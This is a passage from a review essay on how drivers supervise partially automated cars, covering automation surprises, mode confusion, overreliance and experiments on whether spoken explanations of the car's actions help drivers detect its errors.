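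That may be true of a car that needs no supervision, but at Level 2 the designers rely on the driver to catch what the automation misses. When the system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the designers' own aim of preventing collisions depends on a driver who can tell that it is a shadow. Baum and colleagues also see control in advance as a complement to intervention, not a replacement for it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that people in different roles need different kinds of understanding, and that an operator needs to know what the system is doing now, whether it is still within its authority, and how to intervene. This is much less than an engineer needs to know, but much more than a train passenger does.

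The objection also raises a problem about responsibility. If the carmaker understands the system but the driver is responsible for it, the driver may end up in what Santoni de Sio and colleagues, borrowing a term from Madeleine Elish, call the "moral crumple zone", where people are blamed for something they couldn't control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a related problem with pilots, who have a duty to check that their systems will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots can't inspect everything themselves, so designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. If carmakers hold more of the control, that gives them an obligation to inform drivers.

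Saying that a car tracks its designers' reasons also doesn't settle who is responsible. Veluwenkamp points out that many moral reasons may be the same for everyone. The driver, the designer and the regulator all have reason to protect the cyclist, so a car that responds to this reason could be tracking any of them. Veluwenkamp would therefore leave questions of responsibility to the tracing condition alone. Baum and colleagues reply that people can have reasons because of their roles, so a supervisor has some reasons that others don't. Either way, a Level 2 driver has been given the supervisor's role and has to be able to perform it.

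A carmaker could avoid the problem by accepting responsibility for the driving as well as control over it. The driver would then no longer need to follow the reasons for each manoeuvre. Otherwise, better explanations help, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. Responsibility gaps also arise because many people are involved in a system, and because some of them don't know their obligations or can't meet them. The right message about a shadow is little help to a driver who has never learned that the car can mistake shadows for obstacles, or who has half a second to react.

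## What goes wrong when the driver cannot see the car's reasons?

People supervising automated factories and airliners ran into similar trouble long before drivers of automated cars did. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't. One irony is that a more advanced system may therefore depend more on its operator. The operator also needs skill just to monitor the system. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts Bainbridge's point, an unskilled operator wouldn't know what they were looking at or for.

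Another irony is that a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and then has a person check that it decides correctly. The operator can't repeat the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether each decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. For the operator to check its decisions properly, the computer would have to use methods and criteria that the operator can follow, and work slowly enough to follow, even if other methods worked better. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't find the step where the disagreement begins.

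In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blames poor feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman imagines that the captain had instead handed the controls to the first officer, who would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew. A lane-keeping system that steers against a slowly deflating tyre could hide the fault in the same way.

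The crew could have seen what the autopilot was doing, because it moved the pilots' own controls and the control wheel was visibly turning. On another flight, with a fuel leak, the autopilot again balanced the aircraft, and nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading. That prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and see that the wheel was off centre. Feedback can therefore help before anyone has an explanation. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to design such feedback, and thought that adding more alarms was a good example of how not to do it.

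In a later essay about cars, Norman repeated the warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it learn to expect it to work.

### Surprise at an unexplained manoeuvre

An automation surprise, such as sudden braking on an open road, leaves the driver to guess the cause while the car is already slowing. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines how Tesla owners describe such moments. The team drew on 103 interviews that Nordhoff had conducted over Zoom with people who drove with Autopilot and the Beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), both Level 2 systems. These interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average, are the same ones in which one driver described trying each new software release on familiar roads. The team analysed 99 of them, leaving out four held in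 German to avoid translation errors.

The researchers focused on four safety features. To find relevant passages, they removed common words from the transcripts and searched for related terms, such as "emergency" and "braking", within 20 words of each other. They coded each passage for whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes, which represented the manufacturer's expectations. They also coded whether the driver felt safe with the feature and trusted it, which represented the driver's expectations.

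| Feature | A case that met both expectations | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Braked for a vehicle the driver hadn't noticed | Braked when there was no obstacle |
| Forward and side collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the next lane | Gave no warning of a piece of wood on the road |
| Lane departure avoidance | Kept its lane for most of a 7,500-mile road trip | Stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane |
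| Blind spot monitoring | Helped a driver with no peripheral vision on one side | Lost its view when sunlight hit a camera |

Lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warning had a much more mixed record. No driver spoke well of a feature that had failed to work as described.

The reverse did happen, in cases where the driver and the manufacturer expected different things of the car. One driver's car braked hard for a vehicle turning across its path some 200 metres ahead. The driver was sure the vehicle would be gone in time and worried about being hit from behind. Another driver's car kept to its lane, as designed, but passed parked vehicles so closely that the driver felt very unsafe. These are failures of tracking, which better displays would not fix. Both drivers could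 already see what the car was responding to and disagreed with the response, so a message giving the reason would have told them little.

Phantom braking is different because the driver often can't see any cause. One driver thought that on roads with a single lane in each direction, the car sometimes treats fast oncoming traffic as if it were about to cross into the car's lane. That may well be right, and it would be useful to know on such roads, but the driver had to infer it from repeated false alarms. Suryana and colleagues coded these events as errors because the drivers said that nothing was there, but a driver who had overlooked a cyclist behind a hedge would say the same, so some of the braking may have been justified.

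Some drivers used the car's display of its surroundings to check what it had detected. One said they watched the road about 90% of the time and constantly compared what the car detected with what they could see, looking for things it had missed. This driver put the display's accuracy at about 95%. Another said that seeing what the car saw made them feel safer and more confident. The first driver was looking for errors, as a supervisor should. The second may have been doing so too, but mentioned only the reassurance. The same display can serve either purpose, and would score well on a trust questionnaire in both cases.

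The interviews are limited as evidence about reason-tracking because the questions weren't designed to find out whether drivers knew why the car had acted. Suryana and colleagues applied the idea of meaningful human control to the answers afterwards. They had no recordings from the cars to compare with the drivers' accounts, and no second person checked the coding. The drivers came from Tesla groups on social media and from one another's referrals, and Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they were probably keener on the technology, and perhaps more careful, than the average owner.

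The interviews also took place before Tesla moved to end-to-end driving, so they can't show how drivers cope with it. They do suggest that a car can puzzle its driver even without end-to-end driving.

### Overriding a car that is right

A driver who has met enough unexplained braking may start to override it as a matter of habit. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, give some idea of how this happens. They had used the same interviews a year earlier to compare how drivers felt with whether the car had done what the driver wanted. They looked for passages in which a driver mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping the lane close to a word such as "safe" or "trust". Added up over the four tasks, their counts are:

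| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

The two columns differ sharply, partly because of the method. The researchers usually judged both things from the same few sentences, and a driver complaining about a manoeuvre will tend to say both that it was wrong and that it felt unsafe.

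In 13 cases, drivers felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted. These cases are more informative. Seven concerned braking. In the examples that Suryana and colleagues quote, drivers felt safe because they could take over quickly. One driver, who wanted to be able to override the car if it braked suddenly, said, "I keep my foot almost always on the gas pedal."

The same driver, R047, also appears in the 2025 study, describing another incident. The vehicle ahead had stopped suddenly, R047 hadn't noticed, and the Tesla braked in time to prevent a collision. R047 was very grateful, yet was also ready to override sudden braking. Nothing in the interviews suggests that R047 ever overrode the car wrongly. But a foot on the accelerator makes overriding fast, and without an explanation for the braking, R047, who had already missed one stopped vehicle, has to judge from the road ahead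 whether the braking is necessary.

Bainbridge reports similar habits among plant operators. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge also cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their work.

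This material makes it hard to estimate how often drivers needlessly override a Level 2 car. Drivers report the interventions they remember, mostly think they were right to intervene, and seldom find out what the car would have done. A reliable estimate would require recordings of the road and the car's internal state at the moment of each override.

Sometimes the car gives a reason that the driver can test against the road. One driver in the 2024 study described a car that announced it was changing into a faster lane when that lane did not yet look faster, and ten seconds later it was moving faster. After this had happened many times, the driver concluded that "it can't be coincidence". The driver's trust in the car's choice of lanes grew out of these tests. Such trust is better founded than trust based on a smooth ride, but the tests gave the driver no evidence of how well the car brakes.

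### Mode confusion

A driver needs to know whether the car is driving itself before asking why it does something. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which functions are switched on. In 2026 Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers American football team, broke bones and suffered a concussion when his Tesla veered into the opposite lane and hit oncoming traffic. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that he had used FSD for years, wrongly assumed it was on, and bent down to pick up his phone, and that he took full responsibility for the crash.

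The Tesla interviews show how easily such a mistake can begin. The cars checked for hands on the wheel by sensing turning force, so drivers had to apply a little force to show they were there. If they applied too much, the car treated it as a takeover and switched the steering off. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on the same interviews, one driver says it is sometimes very hard to "not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while showing the car that their hands are on the wheel. Another says that if FSD Beta jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's resistance alone will disengage it.

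A failing display can add to the confusion. One participant in the 2025 study had a screen that rebooted about every three seconds, each time setting off a loud collision warning although there was nothing to hit. The participant understood what was happening but thought a less informed driver would not have known what to do.

In terms of the three levels of transparency, mode confusion is a problem of hidden state rather than hidden reasons. A car could explain every manoeuvre perfectly and still leave its driver unaware that it had stopped steering, so the driver needs a signal they can't miss when the automation switches off. Drivers can also make the reverse mistake and believe they are in control while the car is still steering. This is less likely to leave the car unattended, but the driver may then struggle against the car's steering.

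### Overreliance after long smooth running

Surprises teach the driver something about the car, but after months without any, the driver learns to stop checking. Boredom is part of the reason, and so is the car's hidden logic. Suppose the car easily recognises every hazard on one trip and nearly misses one on another. If the display never shows how sure the car was, the two trips look the same to the driver, who counts both as evidence that the system works.

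The drivers Nordhoff interviewed used both Autopilot and FSD Beta and trusted them to different degrees, which allows a rough comparison. Twenty-six drivers mentioned the difference between the two systems when asked whether they were fully alert, and 28 did so when asked whether they stayed ready to correct the car. They generally described themselves as more relaxed with Autopilot, which they used mostly on highways, and more vigilant with FSD Beta, which also drove in towns. One driver said they were "hyper aware" with FSD Beta but "not so much" with Autopilot. Another trusted Autopilot more because it had "never done as much wrong". A third driver had grown comfortable over time and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads.

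Paying less attention to the more reliable system is in one way good calibration, but a Level 2 driver must catch rare errors as well as common ones. Guy Mangiamele, director of the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, told reporters that such a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. For someone who drives 30 miles a day, one error in 1,000 miles is about one a month. A driver who relaxes between errors has judged the car's average performance correctly but is unprepared for the next error.

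Several drivers disputed that automation made them less attentive. They said that when the car kept its lane, they could look further ahead, check all the mirrors and arrive less tired. This is plausible, since a driver who doesn't have to steer may have more attention for monitoring. But people are poor judges of their own alertness, and these drivers were enthusiasts describing a feature they had chosen.

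### Watching the hazard and doing nothing

Keeping the driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel would be enough if inattention were the whole problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether it is enough, in three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track in Sweden. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used video of the 76 drivers from two of those experiments to work out what each had done in the last seconds.

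The 76 participants supervised a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. All participants had received instructions beforehand, and 60 of them had classroom training that stressed the system's limits and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. If they looked away too long or too often, a warning appeared on the instrument display. Thirty of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders when they didn't.

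After half an hour without incident, the Volvo came over a crest. A stationary object, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car, lay in the lane about 206 metres ahead, roughly 11 seconds away. The lead car soon hid it from view, then swerved out of the lane and revealed it again about 60 metres and 3 seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave any warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. The breakdown by group shows what mattered:

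| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Did not have to | 12 of 46 |
| Object was a car | 8 of 30 |
| Object was a bag | 13 of 46 |
| High trust that the automation would cope | 21 of 46 |
| Medium trust | 0 of 4 |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 |

Holding the wheel did not affect how many drivers crashed or how early they steered. The drivers who crashed had also been looking at the road, and all but one of the 76 drivers watched it continuously in the last two seconds. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

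High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same moment, some 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but high-trust drivers took longer to act. The typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Of the drivers who crashed, only about half had started to steer by impact, a third had not put a hand on the wheel, and none had braked.

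Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and people act when the input differs from the prediction. As the car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's view, and a driver who expects to have to steer treats that growth as a signal to act. A driver who expects the car to steer also expects the obstacle to grow for a while before the car steers, so nothing seems wrong until very late. Pipkorn and colleagues concede that the theory doesn't explain why 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Some may have kept track of the lead car more closely or reacted faster.

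This is why a driver needs a correct mental model of the car, as well as attention, to supervise it. The drivers who crashed had noticed the object, and many presumably understood that it was in their way, but they wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. A supervisor has to step in when the car is about to do something other than what it should, and these drivers didn't see that this was happening until it was too late. An eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive, and a sensor in the steering wheel would have detected the hands of those who were holding it.

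The training had not prevented this either. Most participants had learned in a classroom, less than an hour of driving earlier, that the car might not respond to objects in its lane. Knowing this in general did not lead them to predict it when it mattered, after the car had handled everything for 30 minutes. Drivers may need information about the car's limits when the car is about to reach one.

The experiment has weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust when they already knew whether they had crashed, and those who had hit the balloon car had a motive to say that they had relied on the automation. Some may also have thought that the organisers wouldn't let anything bad happen on an otherwise empty test track with a bag for an obstacle.

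Victor and colleagues did not vary what the car displayed, so their results can't show that a more transparent interface would have prevented the crashes. The Volvo was not responding to the object, so it had no action to explain. An interface would have had to show that the car had failed to detect something, which is harder than explaining a manoeuvre.

### Opacity, boredom or distraction?

Many late interventions have little to do with the car's reasons being hidden. The drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment are a mixed case. They were watching the road at the end, but about 70% of them had paid little attention to it during the preceding half hour. Boredom may have made them less aware of the situation before a wrong expectation delayed their response. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the driver would have acted differently knowing what the car was going to do and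 why.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two collisions that killed three people in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was traveling at more than 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary vehicle in its lane. Both times, a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments before, much as on the Swedish test track. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in either crash.

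The crashes otherwise differ from the experiment. In San Antonio, according to the NTSB, the driver kept glancing away from the road, probably at the navigation system, and his glances back were too brief to pick out the stationary car. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, had probably been using a phone, and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The investigators concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to see and avoid the hazard. Explaining the car's behaviour would not have helped a driver who wasn't looking, and would have done little for one who was drunk.

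NTSB attributed the distraction in both cases to overreliance on the automation. It also found that the Fords' collision warning and emergency braking probably couldn't handle stationary vehicles when the car was traveling at highway speed in the dark. A driver who knew that might have looked at the navigation screen less. But the investigators inferred overreliance from what the drivers did, and their findings don't establish what either driver believed the car could do.

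Laboratory studies often do not separate the causes of drivers' late responses. In the simulator experiment in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. In manual driving, most acted before a hazard had fully developed. The comparison shows the total effect of supervising the car, but boredom, the time needed to move their hands to the wheel and uncertainty about what the car would do could each account for part of it.

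Part of that uncertainty comes from no longer steering, because people who turn the wheel themselves know where the car is about to go. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that automation removes this knowledge, and that drivers may look further ahead to compensate. If so, even an alert driver with a good mental model has lost information that an interface might restore.

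Looking away from the road can be ambiguous too. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator who had no other task. While the car drove, they spent longer looking at a tablet that displayed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and a rating of how well the car perceived its surroundings. They may have been bored, or they may have been trying to find out what the car was doing. At Level 2, either motive takes the driver's eyes off the road. Explanations on the central screen would appear in the same place that probably distracted the driver in San Antonio.

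## Does it help when the car says what it is doing and why?

Unlike the central screen, speech lets a driver keep looking at the road. But a sentence takes seconds to speak, and a driver who misses the start can't go back to it.

It is hard to tell whether spoken explanations help a supervising driver, because in most of the experiments the participants weren't supervising. Some drove the car themselves, some played a game until the car asked them to take over, and many rode as passengers. Researchers also tended to measure trust by questionnaire, which doesn't show whether an explanation would help anyone catch a mistake.

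### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

A "how" message announces what the car is doing and a "why" message gives the reason, so they correspond to two of the three levels of transparency, state and reasons. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that*, compared them in a driving simulator with 64 students. The students steered and used the pedals themselves over a 12-kilometre course, rather than supervising automation, but the car braked on its own when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard a voice say "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", with about a second between the message and the braking. A fourth group heard nothing.

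The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, red-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed reliably between the groups. Drivers who heard only the action, "Car is braking", ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, while those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times. Hearing only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", made no difference compared with silence. Drivers liked hearing reasons, and when the car gave a reason, they rated it higher on an index of adjectives such as "intelligent", "helpful" and "reliable".

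Drivers who were told both what the car was doing and why drove best but, according to Koo and colleagues, also felt the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. The researchers suggest that these drivers had too much to process at once. The evidence that they felt worse is shaky, because higher numbers mean better feelings by the paper's own scoring, yet the group that supposedly felt worst has the higher average.

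The driving result needs caution too. Even if the messages had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance of finding a difference in at least one of six measures at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the measures as independent). It is also odd that a message about braking should affect steering. Koo and colleagues think "Car is braking" may have made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering as well. They also suggest that drivers kept wondering why the car was braking. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

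A bigger limitation for supervision is that "Obstacle ahead" was always true in the experiment. The message was as much a warning about the road as an explanation of the car's braking, so drivers could benefit from it without caring why the car braked. When a car brakes for a shadow, the same message is false, and a supervising driver has to notice that, which drivers in the experiment never had to do.

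Koo's doctoral dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* (2014), describes four experiments, two with voice alerts in a simulator and two with a visual display in a real car on public roads. Drivers in all four strongly preferred to stay informed, and alerts before the car acted eased their anxiety. But Koo warns that the interface people prefer may not be the safest. In the simulator, for example, drivers kept to the road best with the longer message, but a carmaker that chose its messages by customer survey would probably pick "Obstacle ahead".

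### Before the car acts or afterwards

If the car explains a manoeuvre before making it, the driver can still object, whereas an explanation given afterwards can only improve the driver's mental model for next time.

*Look who's talking now*, by Du, Haspiel and colleagues, reports the main experiment on timing. Its 32 participants rode in a simulated Level 4 car, which drives itself without needing the occupant to take over. The researchers told them they couldn't take control and didn't need to watch the road. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three surprises per drive, such as a detour or a police car coming up from behind. On one drive the car explained each action seven seconds beforehand ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"), and on another it explained within a second afterward. On a third it asked for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?"), and on the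 remaining drive it gave no explanation.

Participants rated their trust highest when the explanation came before the action. Explanations in general did not raise trust, since the average rating for early and late explanations together was no higher than for no explanation. Asking for permission didn't raise the ratings either, perhaps because participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that announced its plan. However, these two cars ranked equally when participants ordered the four drives by trust. Workload and anxiety hardly changed. Participants had nothing to do, and their workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so it could not have fallen much.

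One weakness is that each kind of explanation came with its own set of events. For example, the car always explained an oversized vehicle in advance and a stopped truck afterwards, so some of the difference may come from the events. Still, the preference for early explanations is common. In an online survey reported in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), all 20 participants said they would rather hear an explanation before a manoeuvre than after it.

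A car often has the least time to explain the manoeuvres that most need checking. It can give seven seconds' notice of a detour or a planned lane change, but not of its reaction to a jaywalker or to a shadow that it mistakes for an obstacle 60 metres ahead. At 80 km/h, it covers about 156 metres in seven seconds.

Late explanations may also be more useful than the trust ratings suggest. A driver who learns afterwards that the car slowed because of a wrong speed limit can expect the same error the next time they drive that road. Du and colleagues measured only attitudes and workload, so they could not have detected this benefit.

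### Explaining a takeover request

At Level 3, the car may have to explain why it is handing control back to the driver. Du and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which 40 people in a simulator each received three takeover requests. Half of them got an explanation afterwards. This group felt they understood the system and the reasons for the requests better than the others did, but they did not trust or accept the car more. After a request caused by roadworks, their trust fell, while the other group's trust stayed the same. Perhaps the explanation taught them that the car can't deal with roadworks.

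People can feel that they understand a situation better without actually understanding it better. In an online study of 225 people, *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information in a takeover request with a version that had none. Participants gave better ratings when they had the information, but their objectively measured situation awareness was no better.

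Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control*, varied the timing of a takeover request separately from its content. Their 23 participants played a number puzzle on a tablet while the simulated car drove. Each drive led to a construction zone, with a hazard such as a reckless driver or a truck with an unsecured load. A beep 15 seconds before the zone always meant that the participant had to take over. In some versions the car also spoke, either right after the beep or 15 seconds before it. Participants ranked the four versions from best (1) to worst (4) and rated how rushed they felt on a scale from 0 to 20:

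| What the driver heard | Median rank | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 4 | 6.57 |
| Explanation right after the beep | 3 | 5.53 |
| Early notice that a request was coming, then the beep | 2 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with the explanation, then the beep | 1 | 5.35 |

Thirteen of the 23 participants ranked the early explanation first. But the early notice without an explanation did almost as well, and the difference was far too small to be reliable. Explaining after the beep was not reliably better than the beep alone either. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra 15 seconds, and the explanation may add little.

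The explanations were also long. One described a red car's lane changes, mentioned that its driver might be ill or drunk, and ended with a request to take over. It is 35 words long in English translation, which takes 12 to 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. When it came after the beep, it would have filled nearly all the time the driver had to take over. One participant said they understood the beep but "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Even with the early version, eight people complained that the explanation took too long or contained too much. Another participant preferred the early notice without the explanation because it let them form their own idea of the situation.

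Wiehr and colleagues found no difference in trust between the versions. The pandemic closed the university before they could test all 48 people they had planned to, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They reported preferences, trust and workload, but not how well people drove after taking over. A shorter explanation might well have done better, such as "Erratic car ahead, take over", which contains everything the driver can use.

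### How often should the car speak?

Frequent messages become annoying even when they are short. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an on-road study by Kim and colleagues (2023) in which passengers wanted explanations in risky situations but not a constant stream of them. They also describe a virtual-car experiment by Schneider and colleagues that compared light, sound, text, vibration and pictures of objects. Participants disliked the text and found the sound disturbing in the long run. The case for speech is strongest when something is urgent and the driver may be looking elsewhere. A display suits routine information better because it is easier to ignore.

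Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, tested whether a car can talk less without losing its passengers' trust. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, 41 people rode in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. On some rides the car announced every event at once. On others it followed a plan the researchers had fixed in advance. It announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and did not mention a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a mild slowdown.

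People felt much less interrupted by the selective car (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale) and found its choices somewhat more appropriate. Trust was practically identical, at 4.96 and 4.95. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71 because of the events the car didn't mention. Delayed messages were about as useful as immediate ones, which suggests that much of what a car tells its passengers can wait.

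Silence is reasonable for passengers who can already see a pedestrian, but a Level 2 driver also needs to know whether the car has detected the pedestrian. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had seen the hazard. If a car never mentions what the driver can see, the driver can't tell from its silence whether it has detected the hazard. One passenger pointed out that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers who trusted automated cars before the experiment were much more likely to find the selective car's choices appropriate (a correlation of 0.79), so silence suited the people who were probably least inclined to check on the car.

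If a car announced every detection, a missing announcement would be a warning that it had not detected something. But people are not good at noticing a missing announcement, and in town they would have to listen to a message for every pedestrian. A brief sound or a symbol might be enough to confirm a detection. Some of the passengers Hamid and colleagues questioned wanted only a short acknowledgement, even for important events.

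### When an explanation exposes an error

A sufficiently specific explanation can reveal that the car has misidentified something. A passenger who sees a pedestrian can tell that "Stopping because a cyclist is crossing my lane" is wrong, but "Stopping because of a road user" would not reveal the mistake, because it is true of both pedestrians and cyclists. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to specific and vague explanations in *A Transparency Paradox*.

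The 39 participants were passengers in a simulated Level 4 car and could not take over. Each took three rides of about four or five minutes. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations that called every moving machine a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two, the explanations were specific but included errors. One of these rides had an error in 1 of its 22 explanations, such as calling a car a van. The other had errors in 12 of its 24, and some were more alarming, such as describing a green traffic light as switched off. The researchers put the errors only in the explanations, so the car drove correctly on all three rides.

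After each ride, the passengers rated how they felt on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Average | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

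Passengers were clearly more anxious when half the specific explanations were wrong than when only one was wrong or when the explanations were vague. They also felt less safe with many errors than with one, but Omeiza and colleagues found no reliable difference in how safe passengers felt between the ride with vague explanations and either of the other two. The wish to take over differed reliably only between the ride with vague explanations and the one with many errors.

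Vague explanations made people feel about as safe as specific ones that were nearly always right. The vague explanations would have been the same even if the car's perception had been poor, so the passengers' sense of safety on that ride had little to do with how good its perception was. One passenger thought that general words like "vehicle" showed a better understanding of the surroundings, because they were correct. Others found the explanations too vague, and one wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green.

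Omeiza and colleagues call this a transparency paradox, since being more open about errors makes people more anxious. Whether that is a cost or a correct adjustment depends on how closely the errors are connected with bad driving. Bayes' rule makes this precise. When a driver hears a wrong explanation, the odds that the car is about to make a driving mistake should be multiplied by

P(wrong explanation | mistake coming) / P(wrong explanation | no mistake coming)

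In the experiment, the errors were unrelated to the driving, so the ratio was effectively 1 and the extra anxiety was unnecessary, but the passengers could not have known this. On a real road, errors and driving are likely to be more closely related, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also predict the wrong path and speed.

The ratio also shows when a single wrong explanation is informative. Its numerator can't exceed 1, so if the car gives wrong explanations 5% of the time when it is driving well, the ratio can be as high as 20, but if it does so 50% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 2. A wrong explanation from a car that is usually right may therefore be strong evidence that something is going wrong now. When half of the explanations are wrong, a single error is weak evidence of a current problem, and the driver should instead trust the system less in general.

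Even a ratio of 20 is seldom a reason to grab the wheel. If the car makes a serious mistake in one manoeuvre out of 10,000, a wrong explanation would raise the chance to about one in 500, which is a good reason to look carefully at the road. One passenger who heard many errors stopped looking at the buildings because "I wanted to be sure the vehicle is taking the right decision". This spoils the ride for a passenger who can't intervene, but it would be an improvement for a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road anyway.

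Lower trust is a correct adjustment if it leads to better decisions about when to override the car. Omeiza and colleagues could not test this, because nobody could intervene and the car made no bad manoeuvres. Their result is a warning to carmakers all the same. A company that judges its explanations by how safe customers feel has a reason to make them vague, and vague explanations deprive a supervising driver of a way to detect errors. (Even an explanation that describes the scene correctly can misstate what caused the decision, which is a separate problem.)

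### Wrong reasons and unearned trust

People readily spot a wrong explanation when they have time. In the survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues, participants saw five traffic scenes labelled with the car's action, each with an AI model's answer to a misleading question about the scene. They rejected the wrong answers in 97 of 100 judgements. But a driver who has just been told to take over has to check the explanation while steering.

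Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) examined this situation in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. An in-vehicle agent is a voice, sometimes with a robot or an animated figure, that speaks to the driver on the car's behalf. In this study it was a small humanoid robot. The 30 participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car and received takeover requests for reasons such as fog or construction work. For half of them, everything the agent said was accurate, and for the other half, one in three pieces of information was wrong. On the first drive, the agent always said what was happening and why. On the second, it said only what was happening, and the driver could ask for more.

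Drivers took longer to take over when the agent was unreliable, 2.45 seconds on average against 1.54. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers spent it looking for confirmation on the road. Checking uses up time that the driver needs for steering or braking, so a wrong reason can be worse than none when the driver has to act immediately.

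When drivers got full explanations, they obeyed the unreliable agent's requests about as often as the reliable agent's. When they had to ask for explanations, they obeyed the unreliable agent less. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the explanations produced unwarranted trust in the unreliable agent. People may well find an agent convincing because it gives reasons, whether or not the reasons are true.

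The evidence for this conclusion is thin, however. The comparison rests on only 9 ignored takeover requests out of 240. Every driver also had the full explanations on the first drive. By the second, those with the unreliable agent had already heard a whole drive of wrong information, which could explain why they obeyed less. The two groups did not differ reliably on a trust questionnaire for either drive.

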